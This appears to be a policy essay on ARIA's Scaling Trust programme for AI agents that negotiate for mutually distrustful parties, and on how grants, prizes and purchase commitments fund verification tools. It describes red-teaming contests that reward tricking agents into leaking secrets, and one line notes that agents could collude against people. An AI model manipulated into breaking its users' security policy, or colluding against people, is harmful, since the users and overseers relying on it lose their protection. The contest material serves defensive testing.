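The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds research with a high risk of failure. Its Scaling Trust programme funds work on AI agents that negotiate and make agreements on behalf of people who don't trust each other. The programme costs about £50 million, or one six-thousandth of the £298 billion that Britain plans to spend on defence over four years.

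ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) divides an agent's work into four parts. Suppose a researcher wants to confirm that a patient has a certain illness, and the patient doesn't want to hand over the medical record:

1. The patient's agent asks what it may reveal and turns the answers into a precise security policy.
2. It negotiates with the researcher's agent until they have a policy that both people accept.
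3. The agents choose or design a method that carries out this policy, such as a cryptographic proof that the record contains the diagnosis.
4. Each agent gives its user a short report that the user can check.

ARIA pays for this work through three tracks. The tooling track funds open-source agents and components, with grants of £200,000 to £2 million for 4 to 6 teams. The research track offers £2 million to £3 million each to three new centres and £100,000 to £300,000 each to 4 to 12 smaller teams. The centres and teams study questions such as how to prove that an AI system is secure, or that nobody has tampered with a sensor. The third track is a competition called the Arena, with an initial prize pool of £8 million.

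Those grants and prizes would total at most £32.6 million. That leaves at least £17 million for running the Arena, for later grants and for helping organisations adopt the tools. ARIA expects to start funding adoption in mid-2027.

The Arena will score agents on how well they complete a task and whether they keep their users' secrets. Other teams will earn rewards for tricking agents into breaking their security policies. ARIA plans to set aside £250,000 in prizes each quarter, plus a £1 million grand prize for every season. Winners must publish their agents' code before collecting the money.

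An earlier version of ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, from November 2025, suggests a game that shows how the two scores can conflict. Each agent holds a private list. The agents earn a point if they find the entries their lists share, but lose if any of them learns anything else. Showing a whole list would earn the point but reveal the other entries, so the agents need cryptography to do well. The same method could let two governments check whether smuggled AI chips had turned up in a data centre, without revealing either the full list of missing chips or the data centre's full inventory.

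### Why ARIA expects too little private work

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) gives three reasons for the agency's involvement. The work needs experts from fields such as cryptography, game theory and robotics, who seldom work together. A public body can run a neutral contest, which ARIA believes no single AI company could do. And developers focus less on groups of agents with different owners than on single agents and their users.

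The argument about neutrality is the most convincing. A company that ran the contest would be judging its rivals' agents, and those rivals might not trust it with their secrets. Few investors would accept ARIA's requirement that the teams it funds release their software under open licences, because this makes it hard for the teams to charge for the software itself.

The claim that companies neglect the area is weaker. ARIA itself says that the AI and cryptocurrency industries are already driving progress in secure hardware and cryptography. Investors have backed Causa Prima's payment agents. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a private contest with $300,000 in prizes for people who find ways to manipulate leading companies' models. ARIA's prize pool is much larger, and its contest also tests whether agents can reach a useful agreement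 under attack. Still, companies that let agents spend their money will want much of the same protection.

### Awards and results so far

The programme is too new to judge by its results. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tooling projects but not how much each received. One, at the University of Cambridge, embeds watermarks in robots' movements so that others can check which instructions a robot is following. Another, Dovetail, designs rules for interactions between agents. ARIA is also starting with two theory teams, one of which will study models that produce a checkable proof with each answer.

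Progress has been slower than planned. ARIA wanted the first grant agreements signed by 12 June 2026, but its *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) lists only one new Scaling Trust agreement above £25,000 from April to June, a £27,800 contract for community building. ARIA also expected the Arena to open by the end of 2026, but its *Scaling Trust* web page now gives early 2027. A delay of a few months could matter more here than in most research because general models may improve a lot in that time.

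ARIA had earlier paid for 14 short projects to help shape the programme. In one, Samuele Marro and colleagues had AI agents negotiate contracts and write them as programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Each program then enforces its deal automatically, for instance by releasing a payment. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro calls such negotiation "surprisingly feasible" and expects it to be useful for very small markets and automated supply chains. The project led to a larger one, Dovetail, which Marro now leads.

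These contracts would be harder to use between governments. A program can release a payment when a parcel arrives, but to verify what happens inside a missile factory, it needs reliable information from someone with access. A state that breaks a treaty may also gain far more than any deposit it would lose.

Most of ARIA's examples are commercial or personal. In one, a delivery van pays residents for the pollution it brings to their street, and in another, a borrower proves that a lender has deleted a financial history. One idea for the flagship challenge was a profitable company run entirely by AI. The Arena will be a small economy in which agents trade and sell real products. None of the seven tooling projects is specifically for treaties.

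Some of the research could still help inspectors. ARIA invited proposals for tamper-resistant sensors and ways to confirm that a physical process took place as claimed, both of which a treaty body needs. But ARIA hopes market demand will eventually keep the tools improving. That demand will favour uses in payments and supply chains, so a treaty version would probably need its own money and a public body willing to test it.

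### Matching the money to the obstacle

Research grants are only one way to pay for a missing tool. The best choice depends on what is stopping people from building it.

| Obstacle | Instrument | Effect in the investment rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work costs too much | Grant | Lowers the developer's cost, C | The funder has to pick a team in advance |
| Developers can't tell what works | Shared data and benchmarks | Raises the chance of success, p | Developers may learn to pass the test without solving the problem |
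| Nobody knows which method is best | Prize | Pays for success by any method | Teams have to cover their costs before they win |
| Nobody has promised to buy | Purchase commitment | Raises the revenue from a success, a × V | The funder has to describe the product in advance |

The hypothetical verification tool from the investment rule cost $100 million, but its expected revenue was $10 million (a 20 percent chance of $50 million). A $90 million grant would let the firm break even. A promise to buy $450 million of a working product would do the same, because 0.2 × ($50 million + $450 million) is $100 million.

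The promise also costs the funder $90 million on average, since there is only a 20 percent chance of having to pay. Unlike a grant, a purchase commitment leaves the firm, not the public, with the loss if the project fails, so a cautious firm would probably want more than $450 million.

Suppose a good benchmark doubled the chance of success to 40 percent. The firm would break even with a promise of $200 million, and the funder's average cost would fall to $80 million. Every other team working on the problem could also use the benchmark.

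Public archives and scores had this effect in protein folding and weather forecasting. Nuclear inspectors could use something similar, because real violations are too rare to test software on. A government could film staged thefts of dummy material at a closed plant and let any developer train on some of the footage, while an independent body kept the rest secret for testing. This would require money and access to a plant, but no new science.

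### A promise to buy vaccines

The best-known purchase commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. American children have had a vaccine since 2000, but poor countries often wait ten years or more for new vaccines. In 2009 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to shorten the wait.

Donors wanted companies to supply 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply a share of this for ten years could earn the same share of the donors' fund. Pfizer and GSK, for example, each first promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent, so each could earn $225 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first 64 million doses from each company. The companies could charge no more than $3.50 for each later dose.

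By 2020 more than 150 million children had received the pneumococcal vaccine. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) cites an estimate that it saved 700,000 lives. The paper also compares it with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no advance market commitment. Pneumococcal vaccination in poorer countries caught up with the rest of the world several years sooner than rotavirus vaccination did. This is useful evidence, but the two vaccines differed in other ways, and Kremer had helped develop the idea of purchase commitments.

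The aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the scheme paid Pfizer and GSK too much for vaccines they had already developed for rich countries. This criticism matters for AI because the scheme mainly persuaded companies to build factories, so it is weak evidence that a promise of payment can bring about an invention.

A purchase commitment would therefore suit verification tools that are nearly ready. Chip makers already sell secure processors, so governments could promise to buy tamper-resistant cases for them if the cases survived a set of attacks. A commitment would suit zero-knowledge proofs for large AI models much less well, because these are still far too slow and a funder can't easily write a contract for a product whose design nobody knows. Demand is also less certain than it was for the vaccine, which parents and health services wanted, because a government may not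 want to be inspected.

### A prize for fixing software

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used prizes to look for methods nobody had yet identified. Its AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and offered $29.5 million for systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. DARPA gave $1 million each to seven small companies so they could afford to enter, then $2 million to each of the seven finalists. The top three finalists won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

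The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew what the systems should find. Systems earned points for finding a flaw and for repairing it without breaking the program, and faster answers scored more. In the final, the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and repaired 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, the share found was 37 percent. The finalists' systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. The finalists released their systems as open-source software.

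Some of this improvement came from better general models, which the teams bought from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that programmers have missed for years. Only eight months after the final, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was skilled at finding flaws and had been developed without a public prize, so DARPA may have brought the capability forward by less than a year. But it left free tools for volunteers who maintain important software and can't pay for a security service.

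Contests like this need known correct answers to score entries against. A contest for treaty inspectors could use staged violations, and another could test whether AI can find obligations hidden in a draft agreement. A prize for the best peace plan would be hard to score because judges would disagree about what makes a plan good.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Public money changes little if it only displaces private work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt of Forethought also recognise that the market may soon catch up with whatever a donor builds, and that new models may make it obsolete.

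Funding applications that the market rewards poorly helps avoid displacement, but evidence from energy technology suggests that the size and timing of a grant matter too. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared companies that narrowly won research grants from the US Department of Energy with others that narrowly missed out. An early grant of about $150,000 nearly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 percent. Later grants of around $1 million had no such effect. The early grants seem to have paid for prototypes that companies could not otherwise have built. Scaling Trust's smallest grants are similar in size, though the findings from energy companies may not apply to AI.

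Displacement can still benefit society if, for example, a grant for a negotiation tool frees a company's engineers to work on secure sensors. The benefit is much smaller if they go back to improving advertisements.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even if the market catches up, a temporary lead can still matter at a crucial time, such as during treaty talks. Funders can't reliably predict such times, but they can prepare tests and data in advance.

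Obsolescence is probably the hardest of the three problems. Software that makes up for a model's poor memory loses its value when the next model has a better memory. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt favour work that later models can still use, such as collecting data and developing ways to score results. A set of staged violations would be as useful for testing a 2028 model as a 2026 one, at least until models could pass every test.

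In November 2025, ARIA dropped a plan to build specialised AI in Safeguarded AI, another of its programmes, because general models were improving so quickly. It put more effort into mathematical tools that any model could use. In the *Annual report and accounts 2025 26*, ARIA's chair calls the willingness to redirect funding "the essence of good stewardship of public money". Scaling Trust has quarterly reviews and mostly short grants, so it can also change course.

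### Bad choices and unused tools

Governments may also fund the wrong things. Officials don't lose their own money if a project fails, and they may favour fashionable subjects or companies in important constituencies. They may also specify a product too narrowly.

The US Air Force provides some evidence about narrow specifications. It traditionally asked small companies for particular technologies, but in 2018 it also began running open competitions in which companies could propose their own. Howell, Rathje and colleagues compared the two in *Opening up Military Innovation*. Companies that won open competitions became more likely to raise venture capital and to win later military contracts, while winning a traditional competition had no measurable effect on either outcome.

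ARIA's call is fairly open in this sense, because it describes what agents should be able to do and lets teams choose the method. But the Air Force was also a possible customer for whatever the companies invented, while Scaling Trust has no equivalent buyer for treaty tools. An open call could easily produce good research that no inspector uses.

NET-VISA's slow approval and the EU's little-used dispute platform show that better research isn't always enough. The CTBTO needed evidence that a new system was safe to rely on, and the EU's platform needed power over sellers.

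A funder can reduce the risk by involving the user before the research starts. The user would state which test the tool has to pass, provide realistic data and set a date for deciding whether to adopt it. The user shouldn't promise to adopt the tool regardless of the result.

### How a funder could decide

Differential development only works as a funding policy if the money changes which protective tools get built, or when. A funder could check this before making a grant:

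1. **Name the user.** Find an organisation that would use the tool, and ask what it would have to see before adopting it. If there isn't one, the first grant should probably go towards creating one.
2. **Try a general model first.** Give the best available models the task for a few weeks, with realistic data. If they do well, pay for secure access and training instead of new software.
3. **Find the obstacle.** Ask developers why they haven't built the tool. Missing data calls for a different instrument from a missing buyer.
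4. **Estimate what would happen without the grant.** Ask companies and investors what they plan to build, and write down a range of dates with a probability for each.
5. **Estimate what would happen with it.** Include the time for testing, approval and training staff.
6. **Look for harmful uses.** ARIA worries that agents skilled in cryptography could collude against people. If a grant would help cartels as much as inspectors, change the design or don't fund it.
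7. **Set a date to stop.** Repeat the second step every few months, and end the project if a new model has made it unnecessary.
8. **Measure the difference.** When there are more good applicants than grants, choose among the borderline ones by lottery and follow both groups.

The fourth and fifth steps need only simple arithmetic. Suppose a £2 million grant could produce a tamper-resistant sensor in 18 months. Without the grant, there is a 40 percent chance that a company will deliver one in 12 months and a 60 percent chance that nobody will for 36 months. The grant saves no time in the first case and 18 months in the second, for an average of 10.8 months. If the project has a 50 percent chance of working and there is a one-in-three chance that inspectors will adopt the result, the average gain falls to 1.8 months, or about £1.1 million per month gained. Agreeing on the tests with the inspectors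 beforehand might take only a few meetings and raise the chance of adoption to two in three, which would double the gain to 3.6 months.
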